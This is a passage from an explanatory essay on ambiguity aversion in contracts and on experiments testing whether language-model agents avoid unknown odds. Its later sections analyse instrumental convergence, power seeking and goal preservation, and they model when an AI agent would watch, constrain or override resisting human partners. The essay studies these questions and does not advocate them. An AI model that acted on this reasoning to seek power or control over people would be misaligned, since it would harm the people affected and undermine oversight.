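When the range is 90 to 110, the contractor demands 10 extra to accept a fixed price, which the buyer considers wasted. If the contractor bears only half the costs, it demands only 5 extra, but the buyer gives up some savings. Mukerji found that the more ambiguity the contractor faces, or the more it dislikes ambiguity, the weaker its incentives should be. He suggests that this helps explain why the US Department of Defense so often uses cost-plus contracts for research and development.

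His result holds only if the contractor is more averse to ambiguity than the buyer. If the buyer in the example also planned for a cost of 110, she would gain nothing by taking on the contractor's ambiguity, and a fixed price would again be best. Under the smooth rule, whether ambiguity makes stronger or weaker incentives optimal depends on further conditions, according to *The optimal structure of incentives in the principal–agent problem* (2018).

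Risk aversion is the traditional explanation for sharing costs. A risk-averse contractor who knew the probabilities would also bear a smaller share of the costs, but not zero, because it would need almost no extra pay to take on a small enough share of the risk. A maxmin contractor needs extra pay in proportion to its share, even when the share is small, so the best contract can be pure cost-plus, under which the contractor bears none of the costs.

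Employers can sometimes make an employee's pay less ambiguous without weakening her incentives. In *Uncertainty, Contracting, and Beliefs in Organizations*, Dicks and Fulghieri (2024) consider a headquarters that must motivate the managers of several divisions. Uncertainty leads headquarters and the managers to act on different beliefs, which makes it more expensive to motivate effort. Headquarters can design the managers' pay to hedge the uncertainty, which brings their beliefs closer together and encourages effort. Dicks and Fulghieri use this to explain why firms so often pay managers in equity, which is very different from a flat wage.

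### A wage and one bonus

Ambiguity faced by the agent can also reduce the number of different payments in a contract. Suppose effort costs him 10. If he works, output is low with probability 0.2 and otherwise medium or high. He knows only that medium and high each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. If he shirks, output is always low and he earns nothing. The principal thinks medium and high are equally likely.

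She could pay him 10 for medium output and 20 for high. In his worst case, medium has a probability of 0.6 and high 0.2, so he expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 10, which is just enough to make him work. She expects to pay 12. If she instead pays 12.5 for either, they both expect the payment to average 10, however the combined probability of 0.8 is split between medium and high. The flat payment saves her an average of 2, which she would otherwise pay because he is unsure how likely each output is.

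Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, give conditions under which the only optimal contract is a flat wage plus a fixed bonus that is paid if output falls in a certain set. Their agent chooses work over shirking only if work is better under every probability he considers possible. This kind of preference, which the economist Truman Bewley proposed, differs from the maxmin rule. Dumav and Khan show that, under certain conditions, a contract of this form is enough to make an agent choose a given action, for three different attitudes to ambiguity. They don't establish that it is the cheapest contract that does so.

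### Vagueness as an incentive

So far the principal has tried to protect the agent from ambiguity, but she may instead create it. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, study a principal who offers a set of payment rules without saying which one will apply. The agent uses maxmin, so he judges each action by the payment rule that would pay him least for it.

An example from Dütting and colleagues, with larger numbers and a story added, shows how this can help her. A salesman makes at most one sale a month, of either product A or product B, and each is worth 80 to the shop owner. If he works on only one product, he sells it half the time. If he works on both, he always makes a sale, equally likely to be A or B. The owner could pay him 40 for any sale, or promise 60 for selling "the priority product" without saying which it is. The table shows his average earnings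 after effort costs.

| He works on | Effort cost | 40 for any sale | 60 for A only | 60 for B only | Worst case if the owner doesn't say which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 10 | 10 | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dütting and colleagues assume that an agent who is indifferent between actions takes the one the principal wants. Under the clear contract, the salesman therefore works on both products and the owner keeps 40. Under the deliberately vague one, strategic ambiguity leads him to work on both because he fears that she will reward whichever product he neglects, and she keeps 50. An expected-utility salesman who thought both rules equally likely would work on only one product, for an average gain of 5.

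The salesman cannot work out the rule from the owner's interests, though someone might work out an inspector's secret plans that way. If he works on both products, each rule costs the owner 30 on average, so she has no reason to prefer either. Dütting and colleagues require this equality to make the threat of using any of the rules credible, and they show that the requirement never costs the principal anything.

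### Why the rules are simple and the gains can be large

An ordinary contract must deter every unwanted action with the same payments, while a vague contract can use a different rule against each one. The best rule against an unwanted action rewards only the outcome whose likelihood under the wanted action is highest relative to its likelihood under the unwanted one. In the example, the rule that pays only for B deters the salesman from working only on A.

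Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal never needs a rule that rewards more than one outcome. Suppose a rule pays for several outcomes. For at least one of them, the ratio of its probability under the unwanted action to its probability under the wanted action is no higher than the same ratio for the rule's average pay. She can move all the pay to that outcome and keep the average pay for the wanted action the same, without making the unwanted action more attractive.

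The principal needs at most one rule for each unwanted action, and never more rules than there are outcomes. If the agent can only work or shirk, there is only one unwanted action, so one rule is enough and she gains nothing from vagueness. If actions that take more effort always make better outcomes relatively more likely, two rules are enough, one to deter actions that take less effort than the one she wants and one to deter those that take more.

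Rules that reward a single outcome may look strange because they can pay nothing for the best result. If pay must never fall as output rises, the best rules pay a fixed bonus once output passes a threshold. In one example, the principal promises either 11 for any output above the lowest or 22 for output above a higher threshold. She earns 21.5, compared with 21.4 under the best ordinary contract. Dütting and colleagues compare such contracts to university promotion standards, which may leave an assistant professor unsure how much research she needs for promotion and how large the raise will be.

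The gain is much larger in other cases. In one, the wanted action earns the principal 40 on average and costs the agent 20. An ordinary contract would have to pay him 60 on average to make him choose it, so she is better off not trying and earns nothing. A vague contract needs to pay only 20, which leaves her 20. Because she would otherwise earn zero, her gain can't be expressed as a finite ratio. This example relies on outcomes that lose the principal money. If no outcome does, vagueness can multiply her payoff by at most the number of the agent's actions minus one, which is three for the salesman.

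Vagueness can also benefit the agent, because it can lead the principal to choose a more productive action than she would otherwise pay for. In one example, her payoff rises from 3 to 4 and his from 0 to 0.2. But when she wants the same action with or without the vagueness, her gain comes out of his pay, as with the salesman.

An agent can protect himself against an owner who is vague about the payment rule by accepting only linear contracts. If she says that his share will be 20 or 30 per cent, he assumes 20 per cent whatever he does, so she gains nothing by mentioning 30. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of contracts gives this protection exactly when, of any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. The class of contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a share fails this test, because a contract with a higher wage and a smaller share may pay more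 for low output and less for high output. In Carroll's model, linear pay instead protects an owner who doesn't know the agent's options.

### An agent who tosses a coin

The salesman can cancel the owner's gain from being vague by tossing a coin to choose which product to work on. Whichever product she rewards, he has a half chance of working on it and then a half chance of selling it, so he expects 60 × 0.25 = 15. That leaves him 5 after the effort cost of 10, while working on both products leaves him nothing. To make him work on both, the owner would again have to pay 40 on average. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can randomise, then for every vague contract there is an ordinary one that gives both parties the same payoffs.

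Howard Raiffa similarly argued in 1961 that a mental coin toss turns the ambiguity of Ellsberg's urn into risk. But the toss helps only if the salesman sticks to its result. If the toss comes up for working on A, he may again fear that the owner will pay only for B, and doing nothing then looks better. Like the customer who heard which crew would deliver her order, he needs to be able to commit himself. Economists still disagree about whether such mental coin tosses work.

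The salesman's vague contract contained only two rules, but a contract for an agent with many possible actions may need many, and no single unclear phrase could plausibly cover them all. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) argue in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* that this undermines the claim that optimal ambiguous contracts are simple, and they study contracts with a limited number of rules.

### Ambiguity in the work itself

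A principal may also gain from an agent's ambiguity aversion even when the contract has no vague terms. Kellner (2017), in *The principal-agent problem with smooth ambiguity*, studies an ambiguity-neutral principal and an ambiguity-averse agent who is unsure how his effort affects output. The agent's aversion lowers the principal's profit if the action she wants is the most ambiguous one, but may raise it otherwise.

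To illustrate the maxmin rule, suppose delivery is worth 100 to the principal, and careful work costs the agent 15 while a shortcut costs him nothing. The table shows the delivery bonus that would make him work carefully.

| Chance of delivery with careful work | Chance of delivery with the shortcut | Bonus for an expected-utility agent | Bonus for a maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 60 | 30 |
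| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.55 | 60 | 300 |

In the first row, the agent's aversion deters him from taking the shortcut and halves the bonus. In the second, it deters him from working carefully, and the principal would have to pay him more than delivery is worth. A firm therefore benefits from its staff's aversion when it wants them to follow a proven method, but not when it wants them to try something new.

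Kellner also found that the agent's optimal pay may fall as output rises, even under conditions meant to rule this out. This can happen because a payment reassures an ambiguity-averse agent more when it comes in the circumstances he fears. If those circumstances usually lead to middling output, the principal may do best to pay more for middling output than for high output. Such a contract isn't simple in any of the three senses, and it would fail if the agent could hide or destroy some output.

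### Leaving terms open without ambiguity aversion

Firms may leave terms out of a contract even when they can put probabilities on everything. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that when a court cannot verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other, verifiable aspects unspecified too. Bernheim and Whinston use "strategic ambiguity" to mean deliberate vagueness.

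Suppose good parts cost a supplier 10 more per batch than poor ones, and the buyer can see the difference but cannot prove it in court. The supplier earns 15 on each batch. If the contract fixes the order at two batches, he makes poor parts, because she has to buy them anyway. If it leaves the second order open, she buys again only if the first batch was good. He then spends the extra 10 on the first batch to get a second order worth 15 to him. The buyer could have specified the number of batches, but she does better by leaving it open so that she can respond to the quality of the first.

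Disagreement about what words mean can also discourage detailed contracts. Grant, Kline and Quiggin model clauses that each party may interpret differently, which leads to costly disputes. Risk-averse parties may then write fewer terms and accept less insurance against bad outcomes. For example, a farmer and a buyer might leave out a payment for "severe" drought because they expect to argue about what counts as severe, even if both know the odds of every level of rainfall.

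### Contracts on actions and contracts on results

Ryall and Sampson compare contracts that specify what each partner must do with contracts that specify what each must deliver. Their results come from a theoretical model, which they illustrate with a numerical example. Neither kind of contract lists penalties. If only one firm breaks the contract, the court awards the other firm compensatory damages, which cover any shortfall between what that firm receives and what it could have expected if both had complied.

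In the example, two firms each choose action *a* or *b*, and each gets a good or a poor result. Each earns 25 if both results are good and 15 if both are poor. If only one is good, the firm that produced it earns 14 and the other earns 37.5. A type 1 firm has a 90 per cent chance of a good result with *a* and 5 per cent with *b*, while a type 2 firm has a 5 per cent chance with *a* and 50 per cent with *b*. Their joint payoff is therefore highest if type 1 chooses *a* and type 2 chooses *b*, but without a contract type 1 prefers *b* and type 2 prefers *a*.

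| What a type 1 firm knows about its partner | No contract | Both must choose *a* | Both must deliver a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is type 1 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 24.1 or 25.3 |
| The partner is type 1 with probability 0.9 | 16.0 | about 24 | 25.0 |
| Nothing (maxmin firm) | 16.0 | 14.7 | 24.6 |

When the firms know each other's types, the contract on actions gives the best joint result. The contract on results then leaves one firm with a small incentive to choose *b*, which is why the table shows two payoffs. When the firms don't know each other's types, a contract on actions may require a partner to take the wrong action. A maxmin firm of type 1, which assumes the worst, prefers no contract. The contract on results lets each firm choose the action that suits it.

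The damages also provide what Ryall and Sampson call ambiguity insurance. Suppose both firms chose the best actions for their types even without a contract. A type 1 firm would then value the project at 20.2, because its partner might be type 2 and produce a poor result. Under the contract on results, the partner would owe compensation for a poor result, which raises the firm's valuation to 24.6. Contingent payments protect the firm from the event it fears here, whereas in Mukerji's example they exposed each firm to it. The damages add no insurance for a type 2 firm in this example.

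The numbers for ambiguity assume the extreme case in which the firms cannot rule out any belief about their partners. A type 1 expected-utility firm that was certain its partner was type 2 would also value the contract on actions at 14.7 and reject it. The advantage of specifying results doesn't require ambiguity aversion either, since it appears even when the firms know the odds.

Ryall and Sampson connect their model to an earlier study of technology alliances. In that study, firms with more experience of each other were more likely to specify actions and less likely to specify deliverables, as the model predicts if experience reduces uncertainty about partners. Only 11 per cent of the contracts mentioned financial contingencies, such as penalties or bonuses. But experience also makes clauses easier to draft and partners easier to trust. Findings from other studies are mixed on whether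 it makes contracts longer or shorter overall.

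## Whether AI agents are averse to ambiguity about partners

The buyers, suppliers and taxpayers discussed so far have been people or firms run by people. Companies now hand some of these dealings to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most AI agents use language models, which learn to predict text from a huge body of human writing and are then trained to give useful answers. Calling such a model ambiguity averse describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about whether it feels anything.

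### Reasons to expect the aversion and reasons to doubt it

People often prefer known odds, and a model that learns from their writing may learn the same preference. Human raters also score many models' answers during training. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that this is partly why larger and newer models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. But the effect of imitation depends on what the model copies. If it copied the textbooks, which report that most people avoid an urn with unknown odds, it would be strongly averse to ambiguity. It would not be if it copied the players in actual games, among whom Ivanov found more ambiguity lovers than ambiguity-averse people.

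The way developers score an AI agent in training could also affect whether it is averse to ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the running example with simulated partners who deliver 30, 55 or 80 per cent of the time. If the score is the average payoff across partners, making the deal earns 55 and the agent learns to make it. If the score is the payoff with the worst partner, the deal earns only 30 and the agent learns to take the sure 40, as a maxmin player would.

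Heavy penalties for rare disasters produce behavior that looks like ambiguity aversion. If training subtracts 50 each time a partner fails, a deal with a 0.55 chance of delivery is worth 55 − 0.45 × 50 = 32.5, and the AI agent stays out. But it would also refuse a partner whose rate of 0.55 was known from thousands of deals, so it is avoiding failure rather than unknown probabilities.

Most training rewards average performance, which favours expected utility. Ambiguity aversion can also lose a player money in ways that look like mistakes, which is a standard argument for expected utility. For example, the haulage firm's customer would pay 15 not to hear which crew had her order. A developer who saw an AI agent pay to avoid free information would probably treat it as a fault and try to correct it. However, training mainly shapes how an agent behaves towards the kinds of partner it meets in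 training. With an unfamiliar partner, the agent has to rely on habits it formed elsewhere, so training may do least to discourage ambiguity aversion where ambiguity is greatest.

### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Bini and colleagues gave a set of classic questions from psychology to four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B). One question comes from the two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem, in which one urn is half red and half black and the other is an unknown mix. Ellsberg asked which urn people would rather use for a bet on red, and then for a bet on black. As with the three-colour urn, no single estimate of the unknown mix can explain a strict preference for the known urn in both bets.

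All four models gave the ambiguity-averse answer in all 100 runs. They agreed less on each of the other five questions about preferences. On the question about loss aversion, GPT-4 never gave the typical human answer, while Claude 3 Opus gave it in 66 per cent of runs. Telling the models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers across all the questions only modestly more rational.

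*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested newer but mostly small models: Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. A typical prompt offered $30 for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices depended largely on the order of the options.

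Risk aversion does not explain this result, at least for the smaller Qwen3 model. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose between gambles with known odds almost exactly by their expected value and showed little loss aversion, yet it still avoided the unknown urn.

A model might choose the known urn because it estimates that the unknown urn has few red balls, since the sample prompt pays only on red. Under expected utility, a model that estimated 20 red balls in the unknown urn would choose the known one. But nothing in the prompt suggests that red is scarcer than black, and the older models avoided the unknown urn for both colours.

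Neither experiment shows how strong the aversion is. A model that expects an even mix has no reason to prefer either urn, so even a slight habit of picking the more fully described option would lead it to the known urn every time. Making the known urn's prize slightly smaller would reveal such a habit, as it did with Kelsey and Le Roux's students, but the questions for models offered the same prize for both urns. Repeated runs of one model are more like asking one person many times than asking many people, so a model that picks the known urn in nearly 100 per cent of runs is not necessarily more averse to ambiguity than a typical person.

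Tak and colleagues also tried to make the models act sad, because an earlier experiment had found that sadness reduces people's ambiguity aversion. They either described sadness in the prompt or added a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the prompt slightly increased ambiguity aversion, while the internal change reduced it, most for large prizes. The internal change also reduced it in the version of Olmo3-7B that reasons before answering, but the larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically. A developer who changes a model's tone could therefore accidentally change its attitude to ambiguity.

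The models' training text probably also includes Ellsberg's urn problem and the usual human answer. Given a much simpler choice between $20 and $30, the smaller Qwen3 model wrote that it could not receive money and that the user might be testing it, then tried to work out the expected answer before picking $30. If models approach the urn problem in the same way, their answers may reflect training text about people rather than how they would act for a client.

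### Attitudes to risk

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured models' attitudes to risk in more realistic settings in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks were steering a drone near obstacles, deciding how urgently patients needed care and investing money. In each, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. The researchers compared how boldly the models acted at the same level of stated risk.

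Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models differed from each other less than people did. How sharply a model's caution increased as its stated risk rose was less consistent across tasks than the models' order.

A stable risk attitude doesn't reveal an ambiguity attitude. Suppose a model estimates a partner's chance of failing at 0.45, in one case from 400 deals and in another from a guess. Its risk attitude is how it responds to a 0.45 chance, and its ambiguity attitude is whether it acts differently in the two cases. Sun and colleagues' method could hide the ambiguity attitude. An ambiguity-averse model might report the worst case, a 0.7 chance of failure, and so appear to have a neutral attitude and a pessimistic estimate. Or it might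 report 0.45 and act cautiously, which would look like risk aversion.

Models can also be cautious when they face no ambiguity. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two versions of Claude sell items at auction. The models had to set a minimum price and were given the distribution of the bidders' valuations, so the odds were not ambiguous. A lower minimum is more cautious because it makes a sale more likely. The models set average minimums of 16 to 23 points, compared with 27 for people, and varied them much less than people did.

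*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging game in which players had to learn the danger from experience. Each player chose one of nine locations, and the farther ones offered more food but a higher chance of a predator attack. Players foraged first alone and then in pairs. In pairs, the midpoint of the two choices determined the outcome for both players.

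| | Llama-3.3-70B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average location alone (1 is safest, 9 most dangerous) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Share of rounds with an attack, alone | 24% | 33% |
| Average location chosen with a partner | 4.0 | 4.85 |

The model was more cautious than people, and slightly more so once it had a partner. But the solo figures come from the second half of 120 rounds, when experience should have removed much of the ambiguity. The researchers' estimates of the model's risk preference also fell within the human range. There was no version of the game in which players knew the chance of attack, so ordinary risk aversion explains the results as well as ambiguity aversion does.

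### Changing what a model is told about its partner

Models might treat a partner differently from an urn, because an urn has no motives. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. If both players contributed everything, they got 16 points each, but each point a player contributed returned only 0.8 to that player, whatever the other did.

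The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. They also told the models to pursue the common good, told them to pursue their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round when it was told that its partner was itself, for games in which both players had the same instructions.

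| Model | Common good, first wording | Rules only, first wording | Own payoff, first wording | Common good, second wording | Rules only, second wording | Own payoff, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

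A model should be able to predict a copy of itself better than an unnamed AI agent. If ambiguity aversion were holding contributions down, telling models that their partner was a copy should have raised contributions under every instruction. With the first wording, it raised them among models told to pursue their own payoff but lowered them among models told to pursue the common good. Ambiguity aversion may not explain even the increases, because a model that expects its copy to match its choice has a good reason to contribute everything, since both then get 16 instead of 10.

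For the second wording, the researchers stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the partner's identity each round. The differences were much smaller, several had the opposite sign, and some were not statistically significant. The earlier reminders may have made some models suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 remarked that it had received "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent. When four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played each other for the common good, telling them they were playing copies of themselves raised their contributions by up to nearly 2.5 points, the reverse of the result in pairs.

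A player may also contribute little because she calculates that keeping her money will earn her more. Long and Teplica describe *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which models that reason at length before answering often kept their money in a public goods game, while other models mostly cooperated. In a single round, keeping everything earns a player more whatever her partner does, so a selfish player does it whether or not she is averse to ambiguity. Ambiguity matters only over several rounds, when she has to judge whether her partner will reward her generosity.

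The prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, has the same limitation. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. The open models tested did not reproduce this drop, and several kept cooperating by default. Ambiguity aversion might make players reluctant to cooperate with strangers, and these models show no sign of that reluctance. But people may cooperate less with changing partners simply because they cannot expect the same partner to reciprocate.

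### When a model predicts a profit and still holds back

Trust games are more informative because a player's earnings from trusting depend on what the partner does. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model receives $10 and can send any part of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers separately ask the model how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. They compare models after prosocial and antisocial training based on descriptions of AI users.

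The model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $2.3 on average before this training, $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training. Yet after prosocial training it predicted that sending $10 would return $12.6, and after antisocial training it predicted $13.2. A player who believed either prediction and cared only about her average payoff would send all $10 rather than keep it. So low expectations of the partner do not explain why the model sent so little, unless its stated predictions differ from whatever guides its transfers.

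Aversion to ambiguity could explain this, but so could aversion to risk. The model might also be imitating a cautious or stingy character, and the effect of the training gives some support to this explanation. OLMo sent less after antisocial training than after prosocial training, although it predicted a slightly higher return, so the training seems to have changed its generosity rather than its estimate of the partner.

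The partner's description also affected how much the models sent. In the main experiment, prosocially trained models sent more than antisocially trained ones to unfamiliar people and to users of AI assistants, but the gap was smaller when the partner was an AI agent. After antisocial training, OLMo sent $3.5 to a device and $1.5 to a person with the same record of exploiting trust. This resembles the betrayal aversion that Bohnet and colleagues reported in people. However, *Social Priors* does not separate attitudes toward betrayal from estimates of how likely it is. A model might estimate that a person is more likely than a device to repeat bad behavior.

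### A test that would separate the explanations

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker's matching probabilities could distinguish ambiguity aversion from a low estimate of the chance that a partner will deliver. If a model holds back only because its estimate is low, its matching probabilities for delivery and failure should still add up to 100 per cent, while an ambiguity-averse model's should add up to less. The bets pay nothing to the partner, so generosity does not affect the choices. The shortfall also measures how strong the aversion is, which choices between two urns with equal prizes cannot do.

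The researcher would then repeat the questions, describing the partner as a person, another model or a copy of the model being tested, and would use an urn for comparison. A model with the same shortfall in every case would be averse to ambiguity in general. A model with a larger shortfall for people than for urns would be especially averse to ambiguity about people, even if it expected most of them to deliver.

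A second comparison would change only the amount of evidence. For example, one partner might have delivered 11 of 20 orders and another 550 of 1,000. Both rates are 55 per cent, so a model without a strong prior opinion should pay noticeably more to deal with the second partner only if it is ambiguity averse.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model could also have learned from human text to give answers that leave a shortfall. The researcher could keep the odds and payoffs but remove any resemblance to published experiments. For example, an AI agent buying parts for a factory could choose between two delivery firms, with its score depending on whether the parts arrive. If the shortfall disappears, the model was probably repeating what people write about urns and trust games. If the shortfall remains however the choice is worded, it may still have come from human text, but it would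 affect the AI agent's dealings as much as any other preference.

The test should rely on choices, because a model's stated beliefs may not match its actions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares models' beliefs with the amounts they send in the trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) indirectly estimates how far a model expects partners to repay trust, using a long chain of repeated predictions that settles on an answer. The result is a single probability distribution, which is all an expected-utility player needs, so the researcher would still need the bets to find out whether the model dislikes relying on that distribution.

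## Whether AI agents would watch or constrain their partners

An AI agent that dislikes ambiguity could turn down partners it cannot predict. It could also try to make them more predictable by watching them or limiting what they can do, which would affect them far more than being turned down. An AI agent without this dislike may want control for other reasons, so it is useful to compare what the two agents would do in the same position.

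### Five responses to an unpredictable partner

Suppose the player in the running example is an AI agent. Besides making the deal as it stands, it could respond to its partner in five ways.

The AI agent can stay out and take the sure 40. It can hedge, for example by paying 50 for insurance that pays 100 if the partner fails, which leaves it with 50 whatever the partner does. It can observe him, for example by paying 10 for a monitor that reveals whether he will deliver. It can constrain him, for example by insisting on a standard procedure that works exactly half the time instead of letting him use his own methods. Finally, it can agree to mutual transparency, where each side shows the other its plans. The AI agent then learns whether he will deliver, but he may use what he learns against it. Suppose this costs the AI agent between 0 and 30.

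| Response | Value to a maxmin AI agent | Value to an expected-utility AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Make the deal as it stands | 30 | 55 |
| Stay out | 40 | 40 |
| Hedge | 50 | 50 |
| Observe, at a price of 10 | 48 | 63 |
| Constrain | 50 | 50 |
| Exchange transparency | 28 | 58 |

The expected-utility AI agent does best by observing. The maxmin agent does equally well by buying insurance or constraining its partner, and better with either than by observing. The partner is better off with insurance, which leaves him free to work as he likes. An AI agent that can buy insurance at this price therefore has no need to constrain anyone. An insurer who puts the chance of failure at 0.45 would sell at this price, for an average profit of 5, but one who follows the maxmin rule would charge at least 70.

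The ranking also depends on the monitor's price. If the monitor cost less than 8, the maxmin AI agent would observe too. This agent refuses to exchange transparency because it assumes its partner will do the full 30 of damage.

### What the aversion adds to a constraint

Constraints can change the range of probabilities in different ways. The table shows how much several constraints are worth to each kind of AI agent, compared with what it could get without them. The expected-utility AI agent always uses the midpoint of the range.

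| Effect on the partner's chance of delivery | Gain to a maxmin AI agent | Gain to an expected-utility AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it at 0.5 | 10 | −5 |
| Fixes it at 0.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Raises the minimum from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Raises the minimum from 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowers the maximum from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0 | −10 |

Ambiguity aversion can lead an AI agent to accept worse average performance in exchange for predictability. If a constraint fixes the chance of delivery at any value between 0.4 and 0.55, the maxmin AI agent gains from it, while the expected-utility one loses. Because the maxmin AI agent judges by the worst case, it also counts no loss when a rule stops its partner from doing exceptionally well. It might therefore require a skilled partner to follow a mediocre procedure for a small improvement in the worst case.

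But ambiguity aversion does not raise demand for every constraint. Raising the minimum to 0.4 makes the deal worth only 40 to the maxmin AI agent. It can already get 40 by staying out, so it would pay nothing for this constraint. The expected-utility AI agent would pay up to 5, because the midpoint rises to 0.6.

An AI agent's choice to fix its partner's reliability at 0.5 does not show that it is averse to ambiguity, because an expected-utility AI agent that put the partner's chance of delivery at 0.45 would gain 5 from the same constraint. Offering the opposite bet again distinguishes the two kinds of agent. Suppose the AI agent can either receive 60 now and pay 100 if the partner delivers, or decline and get nothing. The maxmin AI agent declines because it could lose 20 on average, but if the partner's reliability were fixed at 0.5, it would accept and expect to gain 10. It therefore gains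 10 from the constraint on either bet. An expected-utility AI agent never gains from it on both bets, because it gains on the first only if its estimate is below 0.5 and on the second only if its estimate is above 0.5.

### Reasons for control that have nothing to do with ambiguity

Expected-utility AI agents also value constraints that improve their partners' average performance. A constraint that raised the chance of delivery to 0.9 would be worth 35 to the expected-utility AI agent in the example. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much more general argument, known as instrumental convergence, that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources, better technology and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Information about other players and control over them seem to be such means too.

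Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* both distinguish two claims in this argument. One is that certain things would be useful to an AI system, and the other is that it would be rational for the system to pursue them. The second claim also depends on the costs, risks and alternatives. For example, being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most of them sensibly do not try to become one.

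To test the second claim, Gallow imagines an expected-utility AI called Sia whose goals are drawn at random from all possible goals. If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, however much they differ. With three or more, it is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance.

Suppose one action is certain to lead to one outcome, while two others each lead to one of four outcomes with equal probability. No two actions share an outcome, and the value Sia places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The value of an uncertain action is an average of four draws, so it is less likely to be extreme than the value of the certain action, which is a single draw. The certain action is therefore best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent. It is also more likely than either of the others to be the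 worst.

This bias towards predictable actions looks like ambiguity aversion from the outside, but Sia knows all the probabilities and does not mind uncertainty. The bias is also small, and it depends on the assumption that developers have no influence on what Sia wants, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument.

Sia also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait for nine others, offered one a day, today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. Sia may prefer a dangerous game with many further choices to a safe option with none, so this tendency is not a bias towards safety. In many decisions Sia is also more likely to keep its present goals than to change them, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

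It is unclear whether any of these biases would turn Sia against people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them could depend on how they reacted, which might be very hard to predict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a system can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, much as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals.

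### A partner who may fight back

People's reactions matter even more to an AI agent that plans for the worst. Suppose a constraint would make the partner deliver 80 per cent of the time if he accepts it. The chance that he resists it is between 0 and 40 per cent, and if he does, the deal collapses and the AI agent loses 30.

The expected-utility AI agent puts the chance of resistance at 0.2. It values the constraint at 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 30 = 58, more than the 55 it expects without the constraint, so it imposes it. The maxmin AI agent assumes a 0.4 chance of resistance and values the constraint at 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 30 = 36. It prefers the sure 40 it expects without the constraint, so it abstains. If resistance were impossible, the constraint would gain the maxmin agent 40 and the expected-utility agent only 25. The more cautious agent therefore abstains because of the resistance it assumes,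 even though it has more to gain from control.

However, the maxmin AI agent abstains only because it has a safe alternative. If leaving the partner alone could reduce its payoff by up to 10, perhaps because he might interfere with its other work, its worst-case payoff from doing so would be only 30, and it would impose the constraint instead. A developer who wants a maxmin agent to leave people alone therefore has to make sure that doing so is safe for the agent.

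### Robots that steady their partners

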